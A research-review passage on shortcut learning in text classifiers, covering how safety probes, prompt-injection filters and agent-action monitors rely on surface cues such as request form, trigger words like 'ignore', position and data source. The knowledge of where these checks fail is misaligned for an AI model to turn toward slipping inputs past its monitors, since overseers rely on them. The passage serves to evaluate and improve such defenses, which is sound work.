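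Model size made some difference. In Qwen3.6-27B, which is about sixteen times as large as the original model, fine-tuning gave all the safety features more strength, and harmfulness gained the most. The overall ranking was still fairly stable across models. On a sample of 100 pairs, rankings from four other models correlated with the original ranking at 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning and at least 0.98 for probes.

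### Naming a feature in the prompt

The main experiments didn't tell the fine-tuned classifiers what X and Y meant. A further experiment named the intended feature, for instance by asking the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. Naming the feature made fine-tuned classifiers rely on it more in a large majority of cases, including most of those where they had relied more on the competing feature, though it didn't always reverse that preference. With a 27-billion-parameter model, it worked well even when the named feature was lying.

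Naming the feature in the instruction barely helped probes that averaged over the passage, even though the instruction came before the passage. The instruction changes how the model answers but has little effect on how it represents the text. A fine-tuned classifier learns to produce an answer, so it can use the instruction, while the probe uses only the representation.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance all scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 2 or less. The training prompt named this proxy, instructing the model to give reviews that mention ambiance a higher score. At test time, they removed the instruction and reversed the correlation. The best version of the prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation,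 while instructions that named an unrelated concept did much worse.

These results are compatible. An instruction that names the proxy probably accounts for the correlation during training, so the model is less likely to learn to rely on the proxy in general. Naming the signal is more practical, though, because a developer knows what the label is meant to record but may not know the proxy.

### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

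The direction of the correlation between two features usually didn't affect which one the fine-tuned model learned, as expected if each feature had one fixed strength. But there were clear exceptions. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but confidence when the pairing was reversed. When sycophancy was paired with hedging or with the use of parentheses, reversing the correlation also changed which feature the model learned.

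Most of these reversals involved features with overlapping effects on the activations. Suppose confidence and happiness shift the activations partly in the same direction. The shared part of the shift helps separate the classes when the two features occur together, but cancels out when they occur apart, leaving only the parts that differ. That could change which feature is easier to learn. Overlap can't be the full explanation, because some overlapping pairs showed no large difference, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which pairs would show one.

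The algebra for probes explains why they hardly ever reversed. When the correlation is flipped, the probe scores passages along a − b, and the held-out passage at a + b again gets |a|² − |b|² because the a·b terms cancel.

### How far to trust the feature-strength results

An AI system carried out most of the experiments. The researchers read its reports and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but they did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but are about 80% confident that the overall story is right.

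The researchers worry most about the generated text. A language model that writes a lying passage and an honest one on the same topic may also change the vocabulary or the length, and the researchers matched lengths only in the test cells. Length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner no better than chance. A predictor based on word counts got 67% right, but this is less worrying because Spanish and English, or code and prose, naturally use different words. The broad ranking is therefore fairly credible, but the exact strengths may depend a good deal on how one model writes.

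### How the damage grows with the correlation

Real proxies rarely match the label perfectly, so other experiments vary the strength of the correlation. In the student workshop paper *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two small language models to tell positive from negative film reviews. Singh put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case in a chosen share of the 2,000 training texts, and left the rest unchanged. Llama 3.2 1B labeled 93.2% of unchanged test reviews correctly when trained without the proxy, but 49.0%, no better than guessing, when 99% of the training texts contained it. Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

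The table shows how far accuracy on unchanged reviews fell below accuracy on reviews with the proxy.

| Training texts with the proxy | Unchanged training texts | Llama's gap | Gemma's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 14 points | 17 points |
| 95% | 100 | 18 points | 19 points |
| 99% | 20 | 51 points | 39 points |

Most of the damage appears between 95% and 99%, where the number of unchanged texts falls from 100 to 20. Both the number of unchanged texts and their share seem to matter in these runs. Singh also trained on 10,000 texts with the proxy in 99% of them, which leaves 100 unchanged. Llama's accuracy on unchanged reviews rose from 49.0% to 69.6%, but Gemma's barely moved, from 60.2% to 61.2%. Llama's gap was still 30 points, compared with 18 when the 100 unchanged texts were among only 2,000.

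In the feature-strength study, the researchers added conflict cases, labeled according to the weaker feature, and found stronger evidence that the number of such cases mattered and their fraction did not. In another test, they trained the classifier on three of the four cells. It handled the fourth correctly in 69% of cases but failed systematically when the stronger feature's lead was more than about 12.7 nats, which suggests that even a whole cell of counterexamples may not be enough when one feature is that much more available.

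A proxy can also be rare and still decisive wherever it occurs. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in short film reviews, one only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 25,000 reviews. When 0.3% of the reviews had a planted name, a misleading name cut accuracy from 77% to 44%. At 1%, the classifier got every review with a misleading name wrong. An in-distribution test would reveal almost nothing, because 99% of its reviews would lack the names, and in the rest the names would match the correct label.

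Noise weakened this effect without removing it. When each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and a fifth of those contradicted its usual label, a misleading name still lowered performance by 4 points. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that weaker correlations usually lowered performance less.

### Whether the model's activations predict the damage

Testing on decoupled data requires examples with the proxy removed or reversed. Singh asked whether the model's activations could give a warning instead. The method trains two probes at each layer, one for the label and one for the proxy. Each probe is a direction in the space of activations, and Singh measures their "entanglement" as

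|cos(angle between the two directions)|,

which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. The idea is that a model can represent a proxy without using it, and that harm comes when the proxy's direction lines up with the label's.

Capital letters fit this idea, since they did the most damage and their entanglement in the deeper layers at 99% was about 0.26 to 0.34. Two other proxies had entanglement of 0.15 or less and did less damage. One was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" on positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" on negative ones. The other was word overlap in a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Shared words often suggest that it does, and Singh selected training pairs to strengthen this natural correlation.

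Among the weaker proxies, though, entanglement was a poor predictor of the accuracy gap. Llama's entanglement values were similar for the speaker prefix and for shared words, but the accuracy gaps were 30 and 15 points, respectively. In the larger training runs, entanglement for the prefix was below 0.01 in both models, yet the gaps were still 14.0 and 11.5 points. High entanglement may be a useful warning sign, but these results suggest that a classifier can still rely on a proxy when entanglement is low.

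Singh also penalized entanglement during training. With capital letters and shared words as the proxies, the penalty raised accuracy on the decoupled test by exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of model and proxy. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce identical gains, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

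The classifiers described so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier instead learns how probable the text is under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label, favoring the one that makes the text most probable.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argued that generative classifiers offer some protection against shortcuts. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once the proxy gives it the right answers, but a generative one must account for the whole text, so it has to learn the signal as well as the proxy. They tested this on CivilComments with two models of the same architecture and size. The generative model had higher worst-group accuracy than the discriminative one (61.4% vs. 35.7%) but lower in-distribution accuracy (79.8% vs. 91.4%).

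Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their most controlled test used artificial data with a signal, a proxy that matched the label 90% of the time, and some irrelevant numbers. They trained a discriminative network with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440, using the same data and training procedure. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy at every data size, and its performance fell nearly to chance as they added irrelevant numbers. A matched pair of transformers gave the same ranking.

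Kasa and colleagues' tests on text are less controlled, since they compare BERT with GPT-2, which differ in architecture and pretraining. They rewrote film reviews so that 90% of positive ones were in Gen Z slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English. When they assigned the styles at random in the test, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for the generative GPT-2. They also report overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, which can't come from the same test, because a score near zero in one of four roughly equal groups caps overall accuracy at about 75%.

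On CivilComments, the smallest generative model seems to have failed to learn the task. Its accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 score of 0.833 are exactly what a classifier would get by calling every comment harmless if 88.6% of them were harmless. Kasa and colleagues instead count its worst-group accuracy of 0% as a complete failure on one demographic group. The larger generative models, which are better evidence, had worst-group accuracies of 27% to 37%, compared with 42% to 45% for BERT models of similar size.

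The results on CivilComments may disagree partly because the classifiers differ in how readily they label a comment toxic. Toxic comments are rare, so labeling more comments toxic can raise accuracy in the worst group while lowering it overall. Li, Kumar and Pathak's generative model shows this pattern. They selected models by accuracy averaged equally over the two classes, while Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives the common class more influence.

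Noise in the signal also matters. In artificial data, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that a simple generative method did not rely on the proxy when the signal was nearly perfect. When they added enough noise that a classifier using the signal alone would misclassify about 5% of cases, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one both in and out of distribution. Kasa and colleagues add that the generative method had an advantage because it assumes bell-shaped data, which the experiment used.

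As a compromise, Kasa and colleagues suggest training a language model to predict the text and then its label. At medium size, this model had a worst-group accuracy of 53% on CivilComments, compared with 43% for BERT. But Li, Kumar and Pathak had already compared essentially the same method with a discriminative model of matching architecture and found almost no difference (35.4% against 35.7%). The gain over BERT may therefore come from the architecture. Generative training doesn't seem to protect reliably against shortcuts in text, though it may help when the signal is very clean.

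### From planted proxies to natural ones

Singh's experiments allow a rough comparison between a planted proxy, capital letters, and a natural one, shared words. With 10,000 training examples and a 99% correlation, the accuracy gap for capital letters was 30 points for Llama and 37 for Gemma, while the gap for shared words was 15 and 13. The natural proxy's gap was at most half as large, but the tasks also differed, and shared words can be real evidence that one sentence follows from another. The comparison is a reason not to assume that natural proxies do as much damage as planted ones, but it can't be used to estimate one effect from the other.

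Researchers can make the experiment more realistic by planting only the correlation and leaving the texts unedited. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways a correlation can arise: the label may produce the feature, a hidden common cause may influence both, or the selection of examples may link otherwise unrelated features. Experimenters can imitate the third by discarding examples, as Wichers and colleagues did with ambiance and Singh did with shared words. However, the experimenter still chooses the proxy and usually makes the correlation much stronger than it was in the original data.

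Natural data also contain many proxies at once. When the feature-strength researchers increased the number of competing features from two to six, probes and fine-tuning agreed only partly, and the researchers warn that the ranking from pairs does not simply extend to larger sets. They have not yet tested it on correlations in existing data.

Planting also favors proxies that are easy to define. A program can put a review in capitals and record without error that it did so. It can't do the same for a dialect or a hostile tone, which people or other classifiers must identify, often with mistakes. The noise rate of these natural proxies may therefore be unknown, whereas an experimenter who plants a proxy sets its noise rate in advance.

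## Edits that change one feature of real content at a time

Researchers can test a finished classifier by changing only the suspected proxy in real examples and comparing the outputs before and after. Unlike planting a proxy, this does not require control over the training data. Each text is compared with its own edited version, so differences between texts in topic, length and difficulty do not confound the result.

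A shift in the output shows that the edit mattered, but the proxy may not be the reason. Inserting any word makes a text longer and perhaps clumsier, and a classifier might respond to that. Researchers can check this with a control edit, which changes the text by about the same amount without touching the proxy. Suppose a filter flags 10% of a set of harmless prompts. It flags 40% after researchers insert the word "ignore" in each prompt, and 25% after they insert an ordinary verb in the same places. Half of the 30-point rise then comes from having an extra word. If F is the share of prompts flagged, the effect of the proxy is

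[F(proxy edit) − F(original)] − [F(control edit) − F(original)] = F(proxy edit) − F(control edit).

The original cancels, so the comparison that matters is between the two edited versions.

Much of this method comes from research on natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. In many pairs the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, as with "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". *UNMASK* tested BERT on HANS. The model got over 97% of pairs right when the second sentence followed, and between 1% and 10%, depending on the type of pair, when it didn't.

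HANS consists of new sentences built from templates. The contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues (2020) and the counterfactually edited data of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) started instead from existing examples, which people edited just enough to change the correct label. Such an edit alters the true signal and leaves most proxies in place, so a classifier that relies on a proxy tends to repeat its original prediction. If an edit changes only a proxy, the correct label stays the same and the prediction should too.

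### From a candidate pattern to a verified shortcut

Both kinds of edit require someone to decide what to change. *UNMASK* uses language models both to suggest proxies and to write the edits. Its main test used two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. Both were trained on MNLI, a large language-inference data set.

First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, with the labels hidden, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. Each proposal includes a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. For example, the program for "negation in the second sentence" looks for words such as "no", "not" and "never". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each program matches its description. After the pipeline removed faulty programs and near-duplicates, 172 of 625 proposals remained.

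The pipeline next tests which patterns are correlated with a label. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 combinations, so at the usual 5% threshold about 26 would look significant by chance even if no pattern were related to any label. The pipeline therefore corrects for the number of tests and repeats each significant test on held-out examples. It also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, which means the odds of the label are at least 50% higher with the pattern than without it. It then ranks the remaining patterns by a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and keeps the top ten.

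All ten then passed the screening on conflict cases described earlier, for both models.

Finally, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's own program confirms that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the new text without being told what it should be. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again, up to three times. The researchers then compute the paired shift for each example:

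shift = P(pattern's usual label, edited text) − P(pattern's usual label, original text).

They count a pattern as verified if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, and the same patterns were verified in all three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the patterns.

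| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall for BERT | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 points | BERT |
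| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Both models learned from the same data, so each pattern's correlation with its label was the same for both and can't explain why the models differ. The strength of the correlation also doesn't predict which patterns the models use. The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the one that failed for both models, while negation, which has the lowest, passed for both. The patterns with the highest odds ratios also tended to be rare. The last one in the table occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which gives a model few chances to learn it.

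The researchers also had only 27 pairs for testing this pattern. They suggest that neither model really uses it, but BERT's average fall of 7.4 points is about the same as for negation, which passed the test easily with 421 pairs. They calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw, so "not verified" here is closer to "unknown" than to "not used". The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported. On the pattern with "there" and "no", the average shift over the same 78 pairs was 6.8 points for BERT and practically zero for RoBERTa.

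Comparing the models also helps to check whether the measured effects come from edits that changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted language-inference edits and found that five had changed the label, usually by softening a claim, as when "never" became "rarely". If a tenth of all edits changed the label, and the classifier correctly moved its probability by 100 points each time, the average would fall by 10 points even if the classifier didn't rely on the pattern at all. Four of BERT's nine verified effects are smaller than that. However, label changes this slight would move the probability much less, and RoBERTa, which is more accurate than BERT on MNLI, should have responded to them at least as readily. RoBERTa didn't respond to the edits for three patterns, which suggests that BERT responded to those edits mostly because it relied on the patterns. This argument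 doesn't apply to the six patterns that both models use.

### What verification leaves open

Verification shows that a classifier uses a pattern, but someone still has to judge whether the pattern is a proxy. On CivilComments, *UNMASK* verified ten patterns for both models. Six contained names of religious, racial or sexual groups, the familiar proxy for toxicity. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would count as part of the signal.

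The sizes of these effects are also hard to interpret. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points on average. But when a comment contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o removes them all by default, so a comment may have lost an insult along with its mention of religion. The researchers therefore treat each figure as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. In a stricter test, GPT-4o removed a single pattern and kept the others, and nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT. So the group names do seem to matter by themselves, though probably by less than 43 points.

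In film reviews, the same pipeline found 13 testable patterns, all lists of words such as "superb" or "awful", with odds ratios averaging around 5. None passed, and the average shifts were below one point. The researchers take this as a sign that the method works, because these words express the sentiment that the label records. A simpler explanation is that an edit that preserves a review's sentiment has to leave it expressed in other words, which a classifier can use. Similarly, removing a cue can't reveal reliance on it if the text repeats the cue in a form that the program doesn't recognize.

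Because every pattern must be a short program, the method can count words and compare lengths, but it can't recognize a topic or a style of writing.

### Prompts that keep the form of a harmful request

Such edits are well suited to testing safety filters, because false alarms are a serious problem and the training data often come from a few narrow collections. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. They trained each probe on activations at the end of the prompt to distinguish prompts in a harmful data set from those in an ordinary one. In distribution, the probes were more than 98% accurate for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

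The two classes came from different collections, so any difference between the collections could serve as a proxy. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same task, and usually above 95%. So surface cues were enough to do well on the test, but this doesn't prove that the probes used them.

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to "clean" the harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous content with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. Their example turns a question about making a bomb into "How to make a bread". Every cleaned prompt should count as harmless, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

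The first edit changed the signal but kept the form. In a second edit, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their meaning, so that they no longer read like entries in the harmful data set. Most of the false alarms then disappeared. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the probes flagged, for versions of two harmful data sets, AdvBench and HarmBench.

| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, paraphrased |
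|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76% | 17% | 76% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 4% | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 74% | 0.2% | 64% | 0% |

The type of probe made little difference. For Gemma, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on cleaned prompts as the linear support vector machine used for these figures.

A probe that detected harm would have changed its output after the first edit and kept it after the second. These probes mostly did the opposite, which is strong evidence that they rely on something other than harm. The evidence that they rely on the form of the request is weaker. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sound or look like the dangerous words, and this sometimes produced bad English, such as "How to make a bread". Some cleaned prompts may therefore read like misspelled harmful ones. The paraphrase probably corrected the English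 as well as changing the form. It also moved the prompts toward GPT-4o's own style, and the ordinary prompts came from Alpaca, a data set that an earlier OpenAI model generated. A useful control would be to have GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts just as heavily, in fluent English, while keeping the form of the harmful data set. If the false alarms continued, form would be the likely cause.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probes relied on particular words, using harmless questions from the XSTest test set that contain alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The questions weren't paired with edited versions, so this result doesn't separate the effect of "kill" from that of the "How to" form, which many harmful prompts share.

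When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the three language models in the table were right at least 96.5% of the time on two harmful and two ordinary data sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. They may well be right, but a prompt's form still correlates with harm in these data sets, so asking the same question about the cleaned prompts would be a better test.

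### Trigger words, with and without pairs

Prompt-injection filters look for text meant to override a developer's instructions to a language model. Words such as "ignore" are common in these attacks, which makes them a likely proxy. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set, NotInject, to measure the resulting false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and took those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then discarded words that had no particular connection with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote new harmless sentences using the remaining 113 words. The final set has 339 sentences, divided equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

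ProtectAIv2, an open filter, flagged 43% of these sentences, compared with 14% of ordinary harmless prompts. Another open filter, PromptGuard, flagged 99% of them, but it also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words were not its main problem. A false-alarm rate on a stress test is hard to interpret without the rate on ordinary text.

Even with both rates, the comparison is between different prompts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe a better design, which inserts a trigger word into one copy of each harmless prompt and, as a control, a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech into another. They state that the random terms did not raise the false-alarm rate, but they give no figures. Their main results compare ordinary harmless prompts with the 113 NotInject sentences that have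 three trigger words. In a separate experiment, they removed the trigger words from those sentences, which produces pairs that differ only in the edit.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts flagged | Sentences with trigger words flagged | Same sentences flagged, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
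| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The two approaches give very different results for LakeraGuard, a commercial filter. Its flag rate was 49 percentage points higher on the trigger-word sentences than on ordinary prompts, and Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to the words. But removing the words from the same sentences lowered the rate by only 11 points, so most of the gap must have come from something else, such as the topics or style of the generated sentences. For ProtectAIv2, removing the words accounts for 30 of the 40 points, which is much stronger evidence that it relies on trigger words.

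Deleting words could also bias the paired figures. Removing "ignore" from "Can I ignore this warning?" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and a filter might flag it for that reason. The last column would then be too high, and the figures would understate the effect of the deleted words. Deleting the same number of ordinary words from each sentence instead would show whether this happens.

The two studies also disagree about LakeraGuard. Li and Liu found that it flagged 42 sentences, or 12.4% of the whole NotInject set. Even if all 42 were among the 113 with three trigger words, the rate on that subset would be 37%, well short of the other study's 58.5%. The service or its settings may have changed between the two studies, as can happen with any commercial filter, so a measurement of reliance applies only to the version tested.

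Fine-tuned models mistook sentences with trigger words for attacks less often than the filters did. Li and colleagues also tested language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, asking them to classify each prompt as an attack or not. Llama 3 classified 7% of the 113 trigger-word sentences as attacks before this training and 12% or 16% after it, depending on the method, an increase of six or ten sentences. One of the two methods lowered the rate for Mistral from 2.7% to zero.

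### Moving a harmless question to second place

The same study tested position. In the training data for these defenses, the attack often comes late in the prompt, so a model might learn to treat whatever comes last as suspect. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model failed to answer each. Because they paired the questions at random, hard questions were as likely to come first as second, so the test is an intervention on position.

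On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 with a defense called StruQ gave no usable answer to the first question in a prompt 6% of the time and to the second 90% of the time. With another defense, SecAlign, these failure rates were 4% and 34%. For Mistral, they were 2% and 62% with StruQ, and 1% and 90% with SecAlign. When each prompt had five questions, Mistral with StruQ answered far fewer of the questions after the first, while Mistral without the defense kept answering.

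The Llama results are less convincing than they look because the test changed more than the question's position. The first question was in the user's message, while the second was in a part of the prompt reserved for input data. StruQ trains models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data section, so a model that skips a question there may be behaving as its developers intended. For Mistral, both questions were in the same instruction, so its results are much better evidence that the defenses made the model discount text that appears late in the prompt.

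In a third test, Li and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the defenses on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, which are unlike the defenses' training data. The largest fall in average accuracy was 18.8 points, from 31.6% to 12.8%, for Llama 3 with StruQ. Li and colleagues take these falls as evidence that the defenses generalize poorly to new topics, but they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. For three of the four combinations of model and defense, the average accuracy in this test also equals, to within a tenth of a point, the average from the two-question test. The topic results therefore probably include the unanswered second questions, so they can't be used as separate evidence about topics.

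### Who writes the edits

Language models wrote nearly all the edited and generated texts in these studies, and their writing has its own patterns. If GPT-4o rewrites every text that lacks the proxy and people wrote every text that has it, the two groups differ in authorship as well as in the proxy. A classifier that responds to GPT-4o's style would then appear to rely on the proxy. The verification standard in *UNMASK* compares each edited text only with its original, so it can't rule this out. The best protection is again a control edit by the same model.

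In *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025), GPT-4o placed NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests to six kinds of assistant, including ones for travel, shopping and programming. GPT-4o was also one of the detectors tested, and its false-alarm rates were only 3% to 13%. Kholkar and Ahuja warn that the generated data may reflect GPT-4o's style and give it an advantage.

The effect of the trigger words also depended on the surrounding text. ProtectAIv2 flagged 27% of the harmless programming requests and 82% of the travel requests, even though the trigger words came from the same list. Deepset flagged all of the programming requests but only 17% of the travel requests. A single false-alarm rate for trigger words would describe neither filter well, so researchers should make their edits in the kind of content that the classifier will receive.

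### The same design in audio

A program can make exactly the same edit to thousands of audio recordings, which avoids the problem of a writer's style. Rubio and colleagues apply the paired-edit design to fake-speech detectors by adding silence or noise, filtering out frequency bands, and changing the volume. They argue that editing an existing recording can hide the traces that the speech synthesizer left in the voice but can't change them. Silence is a good feature to edit because silent stretches contain few such traces.

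Besides adding four seconds of silence at the start of the fake recordings, they tried silence at the end and faint noise in either place. For the detector trained on recordings with their silences intact, all four versions raised the detection cost more than fortyfold from a very low starting point. Padding the real recordings as well made almost no further difference. This fits the explanation that the detector treats long silences as a sign of real speech, because padding would then make it mistake fakes for real recordings but would not change how it classifies the real ones.

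The detectors take about four seconds of audio at a time. If a program adds four seconds of silence to the start of each recording and then cuts it to length, hardly any of the voice is left, so the edit removes the signal as well as changing the proxy. This makes the exact size of the effect at the start less reliable. The conclusion about silence probably still holds, because the cost also rose steeply when the silence was added at the end, which keeps the voice.

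An edit can also have side effects inside the classifier. Elabid and Arar found one in WavLM, the speech model that their detectors use. Its first layer rescales each channel using the channel's average and spread over the whole recording, including any padding, so adding zeros at the end changes the values computed for the voice itself. In the fourth layer, padding changed these values by an average of 31% for ordinary recordings and 44% for trimmed ones. Masking the padding in the later layers reduced the difference but did not remove it. An experimenter who padded recordings to test whether a detector relies on silence would also have changed the model's representation of the speech.

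For this reason, they trimmed silence instead of padding it. However, a strict threshold for what counts as silence may also cut quiet speech. With their most lenient threshold, trimming only the test recordings raised the error by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on which of WavLM's 12 layers the detector used. They had also trained detectors on trimmed recordings. If trimming had removed useful speech, those detectors should have done worse too, but the error of the one described at the start rose by less than a percentage point.

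## Tests on sources and topics the classifier has not seen

Researchers must suspect a particular proxy before they can edit it, but they can hold out a whole source from training without suspecting one. Developers often assemble training data from collections that each contain mostly one class, as in Wang and colleagues' study. The source then becomes a proxy, because anything typical of a collection, such as its formatting or usual topics, predicts the label.

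### How well the source alone predicts the label

One way to measure this is to train a classifier on everything except the content. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, did so for ISOT, a widely used fake-news corpus of 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only each article's subject field reached an F1 score of 1.000. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of articles the classifier labels as fake that are fake, and recall, the share of fake articles that it labels as fake, so 1 is a perfect score. The real articles all have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while the fake ones have six other subjects.

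This metadata-only baseline shows that labels and sources coincide in ISOT, so a classifier could score high there by recognizing publishers instead of false news. It doesn't show that text classifiers use the subject field, which they may never see. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, make the same distinction for guards, classifiers that approve or block the actions of AI agents. In one of their data sets, a record's subset determines its label for all 731 records, but a guard may not see the subset.

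In another data set, the average length of an agent's commands separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.905. Among records with commands of similar length, the AUC for length was only 0.607, but a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 still had an AUC of 0.896. Detecting short commands therefore can't explain most of the monitor's success. The number of actions might explain more, since it predicted the label even better than length did and Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't hold it constant.

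Most training data mix their sources more than ISOT does. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 data sets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, to train detectors of malicious prompts such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. Merging two closely related sets leaves 17, of which six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both. Based on the sets' sizes and class shares, always guessing the more common class in a prompt's data set would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "harmless".

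A classifier can exploit the source only if it can recognize it. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the data set, and it was correct 96.6% of the time using features derived from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and 89.1% using the activations themselves. Always choosing the largest data set would be correct about 14% of the time. The source is therefore easy to identify, but this doesn't show that the detectors use it. Even a perfect detector of malice would help identify the data set, because its output would rule out every data set that contains only the other class.

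The 90% figure is an example of a measure called purity, which Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, had used to estimate how much an unknown proxy could explain. They studied 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of them originals and half translations from Spanish. The task was to tell which was which from subtle marks of translation, known as translationese. Topic was a likely proxy, because the translations mention Spanish places more often. A topic model, which groups texts by their vocabulary or meaning without seeing the labels, sorted the paragraphs into topics. The researchers then let each topic vote for its commoner class:

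topic floor = (1 / M) × sum over topics of max(originals in the topic, translations in the topic),

where M is the number of paragraphs. A topic with 60 originals and 40 translations adds 60 to the sum. The highest value they found was 0.62, with 207 topics. They recommend treating 62% instead of 50% as the baseline, since a classifier that scores no higher might be using topic alone. BERT scored 92%, so it must have used something besides these topics, although it may have used them as well.

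Borah and colleagues' upper bound of 0.62 on what topic could explain holds only for the topics their models found. Purity also rises as topics get smaller, reaching 1 when each paragraph is its own topic. With 207 topics of equal size, even random groups would score about 0.53. Some topics may reflect real marks of translation, such as a preference for certain verb forms.

They also tested one suspected proxy by replacing the names of people, places and organizations with general tags. BERT's accuracy fell from 92% to 89% when they masked names in both the training and test data. This drop probably understates how much BERT relied on names, because their name-finding program caught only 42% of the names in a sample of similar text.

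### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

To measure how much a classifier depends on familiar sources, researchers have to withhold some of them from training. Fomin trained linear probes on language models' activations and compared two ways of testing them. In five-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on a random four fifths of the prompts and is tested on the remaining fifth, so every data set appears in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains the probe on all the data sets but one and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each data set.

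For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out data sets, so the share of malicious–harmless pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Six of the data sets have official test sets, so accuracy can be compared on each. The two columns of results come from somewhat different samples of prompts.

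| Data set | Share malicious | Accuracy when training included this data set | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
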